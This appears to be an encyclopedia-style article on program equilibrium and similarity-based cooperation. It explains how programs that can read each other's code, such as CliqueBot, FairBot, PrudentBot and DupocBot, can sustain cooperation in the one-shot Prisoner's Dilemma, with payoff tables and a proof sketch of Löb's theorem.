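# Program equilibrium and similarity-based cooperation: how mutual transparency can sustain cooperation in one-shot games

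## The one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma and games played by programs

Program equilibrium is a concept in game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. It applies when two parties send computer programs to act for them and each program can read the other's code before acting. Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) defined the concept and showed that it allows self-interested parties who meet only once to cooperate in a game where, under the usual analysis, they would betray each other. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), Caspar Oesterheld, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues found that cooperation is still possible with much less transparency, when the programs see only a number that measures how different they are.

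### The base game

Bill has a blue cap and would rather have a red one. Rose has a red cap and would rather have a blue one. Each can keep their own cap or hand it over, they decide at the same moment, and neither cares how the other fares. This exchange comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), where it stands beside the better-known story of two prisoners whom a prosecutor tempts to confess. The two stories have the same structure. Suppose a player's own cap is worth 1 to them and the other's cap is worth 3. Handing the cap over counts as cooperating and keeping it as defecting, which gives these payoffs (Bill's first):

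| | Rose cooperates | Rose defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Bill cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Bill defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

*Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) uses these numbers, as do several other papers on the subject. The general version replaces the 3 with G, the value of one player's cooperation to the other, which must be greater than 1. Mutual cooperation then pays each player G, and mutual defection pays each 1. If only one player defects, the defector gets G + 1 and the cooperator gets 0. This is the *base game*, the game whose payoffs the players care about.

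If Rose hands over her cap, Bill gets 3 by cooperating and 4 by defecting. If she keeps it, he gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting earns him 1 more in either case, so it is the better choice whatever he believes Rose will do. Game theorists say that defection *strictly dominates* cooperation. Rose faces the same payoffs, so both keep their caps and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six recent language models on four one-shot dilemmas, including this one with G = 2, and every model defected throughout.

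A *mixed strategy* assigns a probability to each action. If Bill and Rose each cooperate with probability 1/2, all four cells of the table are equally likely and each player's expected payoff is (3 + 0 + 4 + 1)/4 = 2. A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by switching alone. Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium because a player who switches alone to cooperating gets 0 instead of 1. Either player can gain by abandoning mutual cooperation, getting 4 instead of 3, so it is not an equilibrium.

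Bill can guarantee himself 1 by defecting, and Rose can hold him to 1 by defecting herself. Game theorists call this his minimax payoff, the lowest payoff the other player can hold him to. An outcome is *individually rational* if it gives each player at least that much. The cells with 3, 3 and 1, 1 meet this requirement, and the cells with 4 and 0 do not. The requirement is weak and has little to do with fairness. If Bill always cooperates and Rose cooperates one time in three, the outcome is individually rational even though Bill expects exactly 1 and Rose expects 3⅔.

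An outcome is *Pareto-optimal* if no other outcome makes one player better off without making the other worse off. Mutual cooperation is Pareto-optimal. So are the two outcomes in which one player defects and the other cooperates, because any other outcome would give the defector less than 4. Mutual defection is the only outcome that is not Pareto-optimal, and it is also the game's only Nash equilibrium.

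### Sending a program instead

Now suppose Bill and Rose each have a program make the choice for them. They are the *principals*, the people or organisations that choose a program and collect the payoffs. The program takes an input and returns an action, but receives no payoff.

Delegating the choice to programs changes the game when each program receives the other's source code as input. Delegation alone changes nothing, as Oesterheld points out in an interview with Filan (2026), *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*. For example, submitting a program that loops ten times and then cooperates has the same effect as cooperating directly.

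Conitzer and Oesterheld describe two charitable funds, each with $10,000 to give away. Each fund values climate donations at 2 units per dollar and cleaning up the streets of its own home town at 3 units per dollar. Giving a dollar to the climate instead of the streets therefore loses the giver 1 unit and gains the other fund 2, which makes this a Prisoner's Dilemma with G = 2. If software manages both funds and donors insist on seeing the code, each fund's program can read the other's before allocating any money. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) suggest other cases, including transparent institutions, smart contracts, and prompts that people write and language models interpret.

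The formal version is short. Let PROG₁ and PROG₂ be the sets of programs open to the two principals. If they submit p₁ and p₂, then p₁ runs on the code of p₂ and outputs an action, written p₁(p₂), while p₂ runs on the code of p₁ and outputs p₂(p₁). Principal i receives

Uᵢ(p₁, p₂) = uᵢ(p₁(p₂), p₂(p₁)),

where uᵢ is the payoff from the table, or the expected payoff if the programs randomise. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, sets the game up this way for the payoffs above. This is the *program meta game*. A pair of programs is a *program equilibrium* if neither principal could get a higher U by submitting a different program while the other's stays fixed.

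Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, write the same rule as a line of Python and begin with two programs that ignore their input. CooperateBot always cooperates and DefectBot always defects. When the two play each other with G = 3, CooperateBot's principal gets 0 and DefectBot's gets 4.

Under this definition, a program responds to the other player's program, never directly to the other player's action. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues show in *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* that commitments that respond directly to actions can fail to determine an outcome. If two shops both advertise television sets at $50 less than any competitor, no pair of prices fits both advertisements. Similarly, in the Prisoner's Dilemma, if one player commits to matching the other's action and the other commits to doing the opposite, no pair of actions fits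 both commitments. If both players commit to matching, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both fit. Kalai and colleagues therefore require every commitment to give a definite response to every commitment the other side might make.

Programs must halt for the payoff table to apply. Two programs that each start by running the other will never output anything, and the table has no payoff for that. Tennenholtz avoids this problem by allowing only programs without loops, which always halt. Oesterheld also allows a default, under which a program that never halts counts as defecting. Fortnow (2008), in *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, allows any program but reduces its principal's payoff a little with every step of computation, down to zero for a program that runs forever. Cooper and colleagues work with randomising programs and require only that they halt against each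 other with probability 1. These choices affect which programs a paper can study. For example, banning loops keeps the mathematics simple but excludes programs that work by simulating one another.

### An ordinary game with different incentives

Although the programs can be self-referential, the principals play an ordinary game. Each chooses a program without seeing the other's choice, and every pair of programs determines a pair of payoffs, which is all that Nash equilibrium requires. Conitzer and Oesterheld see this as the framework's main attraction, because it avoids the awkward question of how an agent should reason about another agent that is reasoning about it. They concede that this only sidesteps the question, since the framework requires the designers to be rational but leaves open how the agent itself should learn or reason.

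Kalai and colleagues have a divorce example small enough to write out in full. Two spouses face a Prisoner's Dilemma, and each may hire a lawyer. A tough lawyer always defects. A flexible lawyer cooperates if the other side has also hired a flexible lawyer, and otherwise defects. The lawyers know each other's type. A spouse can also go without a lawyer and simply cooperate. (Going alone and defecting gives the same results as hiring a tough lawyer, so the table omits it.) With G = 3 and the row player's payoff first:

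| | Flexible lawyer | Tough lawyer | Alone, cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flexible lawyer** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **Tough lawyer** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **Alone, cooperating** | 0, 4 | 0, 4 | 3, 3 |

In every column, the flexible lawyer does at least as well as the alternatives, and two flexible lawyers cooperate. The base game is unchanged, so defecting would still earn 1 more if the other side's action were fixed. But when both spouses have flexible lawyers, a spouse who switches to a tough one causes both sides to defect and drops from 3 to 1. The payoff of 4 that made defection tempting is not available against a flexible lawyer. The earliest cooperative program, which cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, works on the same principle.

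Both spouses choosing tough lawyers is also an equilibrium, since neither gains by switching alone. More generally, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, prove that any equilibrium of the base game in which nobody randomises carries over to the program meta game, provided the principals may submit programs that always play the same action. Transparency therefore adds cooperative equilibria to the Prisoner's Dilemma, but mutual defection remains an equilibrium.

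The argument relies on commitment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that if Rose could see only that Bill *intends* to cooperate with cooperators, she would have little reason to expect him to follow through once ignoring that intention benefited him more. A program, however, is a fixed procedure, and the model treats its output as the principal's move. Tennenholtz notes that the computer running the programs need not be the authority that carries out their choices, so anyone who applies the model still has to explain why the displayed code determines the actual move.

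### How much the other program has to react

The lawyers react in an all-or-nothing way. Programs can be subtler, and it helps to know how strong a reaction has to be before defecting stops paying. The payoffs make this easy to work out because they add up, as *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* points out: cooperating gives G to the other player and nothing to oneself, while defecting gives 1 to oneself and nothing to the other. So if principal 1's program cooperates with probability c₁ and principal 2's with probability c₂, principal 1 expects

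U₁ = G·c₂ + (1 − c₁).

All four cells of the table fit with G = 3. For example, mutual cooperation gives 3 + 0, and defecting against a cooperator gives 3 + 1.

If principal 1 switches to a program that cooperates less by an amount x, and the other program responds by cooperating less by an amount y, principal 1 gains x and loses G·y. The switch therefore benefits principal 1 exactly when the other program's cooperation falls by less than x/G.

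In the base game y is always zero, because Rose's action cannot depend on what Bill does at the same moment. Any cut in cooperation therefore benefits the player who makes it, which is the dominance argument again. With the flexible lawyers, x and y are both 1, so the deviating spouse gains 1 and loses 3, which is far more punishment than necessary. At G = 3, a fall of one third in the other player's cooperation is enough to deter even complete defection. A program that still cooperated with a defector two times in three would leave the defector with 3 × ⅔ + 1 = 3, no better than before. The required fall shrinks as G grows, and when G is barely above 1 it has to be nearly as large as the defector's own cut.

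In the Filan interview, Oesterheld considers it unclear how severely one program should respond if the other defects 5% more often. At G = 3, the condition sets a minimum response, a fall in cooperation of about 1.7 percentage points. A harsher response also deters defection, but a principal whose program defects more only because of a harmless quirk in its code then loses more.

A cooperative equilibrium has to meet this condition against every program a principal might submit, and even small deviations can cause trouble. For example, a program might ignore the first ten percentage points of defection and severely punish anything beyond that. No opponent would defect on it outright, but one could reduce its own cooperation by 0.1 and gain that 0.1 without being punished, so full cooperation would not be an equilibrium.

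*Parametric Open Source Games* (Todorov, ten Napel and Müller, 2026) derives the same fraction from a different model. Each player picks a single number, and a player's probability of cooperating rises with their own number plus γ times the opponent's. The paper gives a condition under which a selfish learner, adjusting its number step by step towards a higher payoff, will drift towards cooperation. The condition covers symmetric two-action games in general, and for the payoffs used here it is γ > 1/G. This makes sense because, near the starting point, where both players cooperate half the time, a small change in one player's number changes the opponent's probability of cooperating γ times as much as the player's own. This local result gives only the initial direction of learning, so whether the end point is an equilibrium needs a separate check.

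Repeated play can also make y large enough, but there players react to past actions in later rounds. Here there is only one round, and the reaction is to the program itself. An enforceable contract changes the payoff table by attaching payments to actions, but the program meta game does not change the table.

The x/G condition requires only that some information about a principal's program, not necessarily its source code, reaches the other program and changes its behaviour enough. The literature has concentrated on two kinds of information. The first is the complete source code, or the weights of a neural network, which gives *full transparency*. The second is a similarity score. In the *diff meta game* of *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, each program receives one number for how different the two programs are, and in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), language models receive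 a percentage. Such a score gives only *partial transparency*, because many different opponents can produce the same number.

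## Programs that cooperate only with exact copies

The simplest program that can sustain cooperation compares the other program's source code with its own. It cooperates if the two match character for character and defects otherwise.

```
def CliqueBot(opponent_source):
    if opponent_source == my_source:
        return "cooperate"
    else:
        return "defect"
```

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls this kind of program CliqueBot because it cooperates only with the clique of programs identical to it.

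If both principals submit CliqueBot and G = 3, the texts match, both programs cooperate, and each principal gets 3. If principal 1 submits any other text, the comparison fails and principal 2's CliqueBot defects. Principal 1 then gets 1 if its program defects and less if it cooperates, so switching alone loses at least 2. The pair of CliqueBots is therefore a program equilibrium, and the same argument works for every G above 1. CliqueBot always halts because it only compares two finite texts and never has to work out what the other program would do.

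No program can exploit CliqueBot either, because it cooperates only with copies of itself, which cooperate too. But it punishes far more than the x/G condition requires. Its cooperation falls from 1 to 0 after any change to the other program's text, including changes that don't affect what that program does, so it defects even against CooperateBot.

### How a program can check for its own text

The pseudocode does not show how the program obtains `my_source`, its own text. Tennenholtz's programming language has a keyword that stands for the text of the program containing it. In a language without such a keyword, a program that receives only its opponent's code must obtain its own text another way. Rubinstein (1998) explains in *Modeling Bounded Rationality* that the program cannot simply store its own full text, because a program is always longer than the text stored inside it.

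The solution is to store part of the program as data and use that data twice. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, gives a 37-line version in BASIC. The first 18 lines are instructions, the next 18 repeat those instructions as data, each preceded by the word DATA, and the last line is END. To test an opponent's code, the program goes through its stored data twice. On the first pass, it checks that the opponent's first 18 lines match the data. On the second, it puts DATA in front of each stored line and checks that the opponent's next 18 lines match the result. Finally, it checks that the last line is END. An opponent that passes has the same instructions and data, so it is the same program. The data doesn't have to contain a copy of itself, because the program can rebuild the data lines by adding DATA to the stored instructions.

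This technique is known as *quining*. Kleene's recursion theorem, a result from 1938, guarantees that something equivalent is possible in any general-purpose programming language.

### From Rapoport's argument to program equilibrium

CliqueBot is about two decades older than the term "program equilibrium". Howard traces the idea behind it to the game theorist Anatol Rapoport, who argued in 1966 that two completely rational players in the same situation will reach the same decision, just as two good students get the same answer to a sum. A player who cooperates can therefore expect cooperation in return. The argument is controversial, since neither player's choice causes the other's. Howard replaced the players with programs to avoid the "murky waters" of free will and backwards causation. A program can check whether the other player is similar. The idea of letting it check came from the game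 theorist Ken Binmore, who suggested studying players with their Gödel numbers (numerical encodings of their programs) written on their foreheads.

R. Preston McAfee had already found the self-recognising program and applied it to the Prisoner's Dilemma in an unpublished 1984 paper, *Effective Computability in Economic Decisions*. McAfee specified the program using recursion theory, the branch of logic that studies what can be computed. Howard learned of this work only when the 1988 paper was about to be printed.

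Besides the BASIC program, Howard contributed an imaginary tournament in which five copies of DefectBot and five of the self-recognising program each play every other entrant once. A DefectBot gets 1 point from each of its nine games. A self-recognising program gets 1 point from each of its five games against DefectBots and G, the reward for mutual cooperation, from each of the other four. Howard used G = 2, which gives the self-recognising program 13 points and DefectBot 9. With G = 3, the self-recognising program would get 17. In a population made up entirely of self-recognising programs, a small group of invaders would do badly and die out.

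One could object that two players with the same program are really one player and so face no dilemma. Howard replies that a more sophisticated version could compare only the subroutine that handles the Prisoner's Dilemma, so the two programs could differ in everything else. One can also write two different programs, each of which recognises the other but not itself.

Rubinstein recast the idea as a game in which each player chooses a machine, and showed that two self-recognising machines, each following the rule "I play C if and only if my opponent is like me", are a Nash equilibrium. The rule depends on the other machine rather than its action, so it avoids the ambiguity that arises when two players each commit to matching the other's action.

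Tennenholtz arrived at the same program from computer science, starting from John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. The 2004 paper defined program equilibrium and proved a general theorem about which outcomes such programs can produce.

### Tennenholtz's folk theorem

The theorem states that in any game with finitely many players and actions, every individually rational combination of strategies, including mixed ones, is the outcome of some program equilibrium. Game theorists call this kind of result a *folk theorem*, after a similar theorem about repeated games.

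With two players, the proof goes as follows. Choose an individually rational pair of strategies, s₁ for player 1 and s₂ for player 2. Both principals then submit this program:

```
if opponent_source != my_source:
    play the strategy that holds the opponent to its minimax payoff
else if I am player 1:
    play s1
else:
    play s2
```

The program must be told which player it is acting for, because the two copies have the same text but may have to act differently. If both principals submit it, the texts match and the programs play s₁ and s₂. If one principal submits anything else, the other's program punishes that principal, who then gets at most the minimax payoff, whatever the new program does. Since s₁ and s₂ are individually rational, they give that principal at least as much, so deviating brings no gain. With more players, the program checks every other player's text and punishes the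 one who deviated.

In a repeated game, players punish a deviation in later rounds. Here the programs punish it in the same round, because it is visible in the source code before anyone acts.

In every program equilibrium, each player gets at least their minimax payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, any principal can guarantee a payoff of at least 1 by submitting DefectBot, so a principal who was getting less would switch to it.

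The theorem assumes that the players randomise independently. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, independent randomising can reach every pair of expected payoffs that a shared lottery could produce, because the payoffs are additive. In other games, the assumption can rule out good outcomes. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, give an example in which each player can fight or relinquish. If both fight, they get 2 each. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both relinquish, they get nothing. A coin toss to decide who relinquishes would give each an expected 5. Without a shared coin, the best equal expected payoff is 3⅛, when each fights with probability 5/8.

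Kalai and colleagues replace programs with *commitment devices*, a broader category that includes the flexible lawyer and anything else that responds to the other player's device. In their construction, each device specifies a target outcome, which can be a lottery, and a number between 0 and 1 that its player drew at random. If the targets match, the devices add the two numbers, drop the whole-number part and use the rest to draw the outcome. As long as one player draws uniformly at random, the result is also uniformly random, so the other player cannot bias it. If the targets differ, each device plays a fallback action that its player chose in advance to punish the other player. Kalai and colleagues use this shared lottery to prove the folk theorem for correlated outcomes as well, including the even split of 5 each. Players can also decline to use a device and play the original game.

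### Many equilibria, some of them very unequal

Folk theorems support bad outcomes as easily as good ones. Suppose the target in the compare-and-punish program is that player 1 always cooperates and player 2 cooperates half the time. By the payoff formula, with G = 3,

U₁ = 3 × ½ + (1 − 1) = 1.5

U₂ = 3 × 1 + (1 − ½) = 3.5.

Both payoffs are above 1, so this is a program equilibrium. Principal 1 would prefer an equal split, but if principal 1 submitted an ordinary CliqueBot to try to get one, the texts would differ, both programs would defect, and principal 1 would get 1 instead of 1.5. Principal 1's best reply to the unequal program is therefore to submit the same program.

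More generally, if player 1 always cooperates and player 2 cooperates with probability q, the payoffs are 3q and 4 − q. Every q from 1/3 to 1 gives an equilibrium:

| Player 2's probability of cooperating | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 3/4 | 2.25 | 3.25 |
| 1/2 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 1/3 | 1 | 3⅔ |

A mirror-image set of equilibria favours player 1. There are also wasteful equilibria, such as mutual defection between two DefectBots. Ruling these out would not help to choose among the equilibria in the table and their mirror images, because all of them are Pareto-optimal.

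In the divorce example, each spouse had a reason to hire the flexible lawyer, who did at least as well as the alternatives whatever the other spouse chose. When principals can submit any program, no program has this advantage. The only way to get 3 against a version of CliqueBot is to submit exactly that version, so no single program is a best reply to two versions with different wording.

The principals therefore have to settle on one equilibrium. Kalai and colleagues compare them to a buyer and a seller in a real estate office with a large, perhaps infinite, stock of contracts. A sale goes through only if both sign the same contract, which is hard to imagine if they have not spoken. If they can talk first, they will probably manage it, even if nothing they say is binding. Similarly, once each principal expects the other to submit a particular text, neither has a reason to break the agreement,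 but they still have to reach it, and the theorem does not help them bargain over who gets 3.5.

### Brittleness

Two principals who both want mutual cooperation and both write CliqueBot can still fail to cooperate. Suppose one calls the input `opponent_source` and the other calls it `other_source`. The texts differ, so both programs defect and each principal gets 1 instead of 3. If there were ten equally natural ways to write the program and each principal picked one at random, their programs would match one time in ten. Each principal's expected payoff would be 3 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.9 = 1.2, hardly better than the 1 from mutual defection.

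Programs that cooperate only with exact copies also defect against each other when they are written in different programming languages. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues point out in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* that McAfee's program and Howard's would have defected against each other, even though they implement the same idea.

Howard was aware that inserting a few spaces into one line of the BASIC program, and into the matching line of data, creates a new type that cooperates only with its own copies. Barasz and colleagues compare a population of such programs to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques". In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2019) considers the exact-copy equilibrium unlikely to arise in practice.

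The definition of equilibrium does not capture the risk that two principals submit CliqueBots with different texts. Such a pair is not in equilibrium, since either principal could get 3 by switching to the other's text. But the principals choose without seeing each other's programs, so neither knows which text to switch to. The equilibrium argument shows only that neither would switch away from a common text if each expected the other to submit it.

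One possible fix is to give the program a list of other programs to cooperate with. LaVictoire and colleagues find this inelegant. The list has to be restricted to programs that would cooperate back, and the two programmers still have to anticipate each other. Nakayama extends Howard's program to a "kinship-recognizing" one, which also cooperates with programs similar to it in a precisely defined sense, but someone has to choose the definition of similarity. The devices of Kalai and colleagues compare only the targets they name, so small differences elsewhere do not prevent cooperation. But both players must name exactly the same target and choose their devices from a common menu.

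### Reasoning about behaviour instead of text

Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013), in *Program equilibrium—a program reasoning approach*, object that comparing programs' texts tests for the wrong thing, since many different texts can define the same program. Ideally, a program would cooperate if the other one *behaved* the same way. But whether two programs behave alike is undecidable in general, meaning no algorithm gives the right answer for every pair.

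They therefore work with a much simpler language and have each program check something narrower, such as whether the other program will cooperate with it. The approach draws on *model checking*, an established method for testing whether a system, typically one with finitely many states, has some property. A strategy in their model is a decision tree with a condition on each branch, and the conditions can refer to what the other players do, even later in the game. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, the tree has a single fork, where the player cooperates if the condition holds and defects otherwise. The condition can simply be that the other player cooperates, so two players can cooperate without having written identical programs.

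This brings back the circularity that text comparison avoided. Van der Hoek and colleagues call an outcome *coherent* if the conditions in each player's program justify what that player does. As with commitments that respond directly to actions, some pairs of programs have two coherent outcomes and others have none. Van der Hoek and colleagues identify a condition under which there is exactly one. They also prove that checking whether a coherent outcome exists is NP-complete in general, so no known method is fast on every large case.

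Barasz and colleagues object that many interesting cases have several such outcomes or none, so the approach is not an algorithm. This also affects the equilibrium analysis, because a principal cannot compare two programs without knowing the payoff from each. Barasz and colleagues instead have each program search for a proof that its opponent will cooperate. Cooperation still depends on behaviour, but every pair of these programs has a definite outcome.

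## Programs that cooperate when they find a proof

Barasz and colleagues propose a program called FairBot, which cooperates if there is a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it and otherwise defects.

```
def FairBot(opponent_source):
    if there is a proof that opponent(FairBot) == "cooperate":
        return "cooperate"
    else:
        return "defect"
```

The proofs are in Peano Arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the natural numbers. PA can express statements about what a program outputs because a program is a finite text, and any finite text can be encoded as a number. FairBot refers to its own text by quining, as CliqueBot does.

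CooperateBot's code is a single instruction, so it is easy to prove that it cooperates, and FairBot cooperates with it. FairBot defects against DefectBot because, as long as PA proves only true statements, there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates.

The outcome is much harder to see when FairBot meets itself. FairBot cooperates with itself only if there is a proof that it does. If such a proof exists, both programs cooperate, and if none exists, both defect. Either possibility looks consistent. Critch and colleagues put a version of this puzzle to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty over several talks, with around five minutes for discussion in small groups. About 95% predicted defection. They usually reasoned that a proof would have to show that the program proves that the program proves, and so on without end, so no finite proof could exist.

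The two programs cooperate. Vladimir Slepnev first showed this in an unpublished draft, using a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

### Löb's theorem

Let C be any statement that PA can express, and write □C for the statement "PA has a proof of C". Then □C → C means "if C is provable, then C is true". One might expect PA to prove this for every C, as a modest expression of confidence in its own proofs. Löb's theorem rules that out. PA can prove □C → C only when it can prove C itself. With ⊢ for "PA proves", the theorem is:

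If ⊢ □C → C, then ⊢ C.

The proof uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let Ψ be the sentence "if this sentence is provable, then C", and assume that PA proves □C → C.

1. Suppose Ψ is provable. PA can then also prove that Ψ is provable, because checking a proof is a mechanical procedure that PA can describe. Combining Ψ with the fact that Ψ is provable gives a proof of C. So □Ψ → □C.
2. By assumption □C → C, so □Ψ → C.
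3. This is exactly what Ψ asserts, so PA has now proved Ψ.
4. Since PA has proved Ψ, it can prove □Ψ, and step 2 then gives C.

The endless chain of proofs about proofs never appears, because a single self-referring sentence does the work of the whole chain.

Let C be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot", and let □C mean that C has a proof in PA. If C has a proof, FairBot's code makes it cooperate, so C is true. This reasoning can be formalized in PA, so PA proves □C → C. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves C. The proof that FairBot searches for therefore exists, and both copies cooperate.

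This version of the argument relies on the two programs being the same, which Barasz and colleagues call a "tidy logical accident". They also give one that does not. Suppose two principals write FairBot separately. Let A be the statement that principal 1's program cooperates with principal 2's, and B the statement that principal 2's program cooperates with principal 1's. The two programs' code gives

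□A → B and □B → A.

A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of A and a proof of B, so □(A and B) → (A and B). Löb's theorem, applied to "A and B", then proves both A and B. This argument doesn't depend on how either program is worded, so FairBot, unlike CliqueBot, is robust, and two versions of it cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages.

The same reasoning can't prove mutual defection. FairBot cooperates when it finds a proof of cooperation, but a proof of defection has no effect on it, so "FairBot defects" is not self-fulfilling in the way that "FairBot cooperates" is.

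### Why defectors cannot exploit FairBot

A proof system is *sound* if everything it proves is true. FairBot cooperates only when PA proves that the opponent cooperates, so if PA is sound, FairBot never gets the payoff of 0 that goes to a cooperator whose opponent defects. Barasz and colleagues call a program with this property *unexploitable*.

Two FairBots are in equilibrium because neither principal can gain by switching programs. Each gets 3 when both submit FairBot. FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so a principal who switches to a program that defects gets 1 instead of the 4 earned by defecting against a cooperator. A principal who switches to another program that cooperates gets at most 3. The same comparison works for every G above 1.

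Barasz and colleagues show that FairBot can cooperate with a version of itself that uses different axioms, provided both proof systems include a common core in which the Löb argument works. In one of their examples, one program uses PA plus the axiom "PA is consistent" and the other uses PA plus the axiom "PA is inconsistent". The programs cooperate even though these axioms contradict each other. But the second axiom is false, so the version of FairBot that uses it can be exploited. It would cooperate with an opponent that cooperates only if PA is inconsistent, and that opponent would defect.

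FairBot also responds to what the other program does, regardless of how it is written, as van der Hoek and colleagues wanted. Barasz and colleagues prove this for a whole class of programs called *modal agents*, whose actions depend only on what is provable about the opponent's behaviour. If PA can prove that two opponents always act alike, a modal agent treats them alike, whereas CliqueBot may treat them differently.

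Proof search does not provide a way to choose among cooperative outcomes. According to Barasz and colleagues, when a game has several such outcomes, the natural counterparts of FairBot leave the principals with a coordination or bargaining problem, much like the one over who gets 3.5.

### PrudentBot

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and gets 3, although defecting would have earned 4. Barasz and colleagues consider this a fault. Their admittedly facetious example is a person with a cold who is deciding whether to go out and risk infecting friends. The virus could mutate and put the person in hospital, but it almost certainly won't, so the person is formally in a Prisoner's Dilemma with an unconditional cooperator, the virus. Yet nobody would infect their friends to repay the virus for not mutating. Many other things in the world fit the description of CooperateBot equally well, and people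 exploit them without hesitation.

PrudentBot corrects the fault by adding a check. It cooperates only if both of these hold:

- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot.

PA+1 is PA with one more axiom, which states that PA is consistent. CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot and so fails the check, and PrudentBot defects against it. PrudentBot still cooperates with FairBot and with other PrudentBots, and it is unexploitable for the same reason as FairBot. With G = 3, the program in each row earns its principal the following against the program in each column:

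| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CliqueBot** | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| **PrudentBot** | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

PrudentBot needs the stronger system, PA+1, to cooperate with another PrudentBot. If it used PA for both checks, it would defect against its own copies. The DefectBot check requires a proof that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot. It does defect, because PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. But proving that PA has no such proof means ruling out that PA is inconsistent, since an inconsistent system proves everything. PA cannot do this. If it could prove that no contradiction is provable, it would have proved □C → C for a contradiction C, and by Löb's theorem it would then prove C. (This special case is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.) PA+1 has the consistency of PA as an axiom, so it can prove that PrudentBot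 defects against DefectBot. Löb's theorem then settles the other check, FairBot's condition, as before.

Barasz and colleagues prove that no modal agent can cooperate with FairBot and defect against CooperateBot if it considers only how the opponent treats the agent itself. If the agent cooperates with FairBot, then FairBot provably cooperates with it, and so does CooperateBot. To tell the two apart, the agent has to consider how they treat another program, such as DefectBot.

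No program, including PrudentBot, can do best against every opponent, because for any program X, someone could write an opponent that cooperates with everyone except X. Barasz and colleagues also describe TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot. PrudentBot defects against DefectBot, as it requires its partners to do, so TrollBot defects against PrudentBot. Barasz and colleagues do not expect such an opponent to arise naturally, but they have no formal reason to exclude it.

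### Searches with a length limit

As described so far, FairBot and PrudentBot can't actually be run, because a search through all possible proofs never ends if the proof it is looking for doesn't exist. LaVictoire and colleagues treat such agents as consulting an oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether a statement is provable. They also have a Haskell program that works out how two such agents would act, but it does this by analysing the agents from outside, without carrying out their searches.

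Limiting the search to proofs of at most k characters ensures that the program halts. Critch and colleagues call this version of FairBot "DUPOC" (short for "defect unless proof of cooperation"), and Duclaux and colleagues call it "DupocBot".

```
def DupocBot_k(opponent_source):
    if some proof of at most k characters shows
       that opponent(DupocBot_k) == "cooperate":
        return "cooperate"
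    else:
        return "defect"
```

It is no longer obvious that Löb's theorem helps, since the proof it promises might be longer than k. Critch (2016) supplied a version for limited proofs. Let p[k] be a statement about the number k, and write □ₖ for "has a proof of at most k characters". The theorem, in the form that matters here, is:

Suppose it is provable that, for every k above some k₁, if p[k] has a proof of at most k characters, then p[k] holds. Then there is a threshold k₂ such that p[k] has a proof of at most k characters for every k above k₂.

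For DupocBot, p[k] is the statement that DupocBot with limit k cooperates with its own copy. DupocBot's code makes the assumption true, so for large enough k the proof fits within the limit and both copies cooperate. The proof fits because a single argument covers every large k. Applying that argument to a particular k adds little length beyond writing down k itself, and the number of digits in k grows far more slowly than k (a billion has only ten digits).

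The limit on proof length matters even in trivial cases. Critch and colleagues give the example of CupodBot (short for "cooperate unless proof of defection"), which searches for a proof that its opponent defects, defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates. Against DefectBot with a limit of ten characters, CupodBot cooperates and gets 0, because the proof is too long to fit. With a limit of a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, the proof fits easily and CupodBot defects.

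Two CupodBots with a large limit defect against each other, even though CupodBot looks like the more generous program. By soundness, it defects only against opponents that defect, so it never exploits anyone, whereas DupocBot defects whenever it fails to find a proof of cooperation. The argument is the same as for DupocBot, with the actions exchanged. A short proof that CupodBot defects against its copy would make it defect, and by the bounded theorem such a proof exists. The principals of two CupodBots therefore earn 1 each, while those of two DupocBots earn 3 each. Critch and colleagues suggest that the same could happen to institutions, and advise those about to reveal their inner workings to switch from a CupodBot-like policy to a DupocBot-like one before doing so.

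DupocBot cooperates with more than its own copies. Critch proves that it cooperates with any opponent that meets a fairness condition, which is roughly that the opponent cooperates with every program whose cooperation is easy enough to verify. However, if a program cooperates but its code is so tangled that no proof of at most k characters shows this, DupocBot defects and the program's principal gets 0. Principals who expect to meet DupocBot therefore have a reason to submit code that is easy to analyse.

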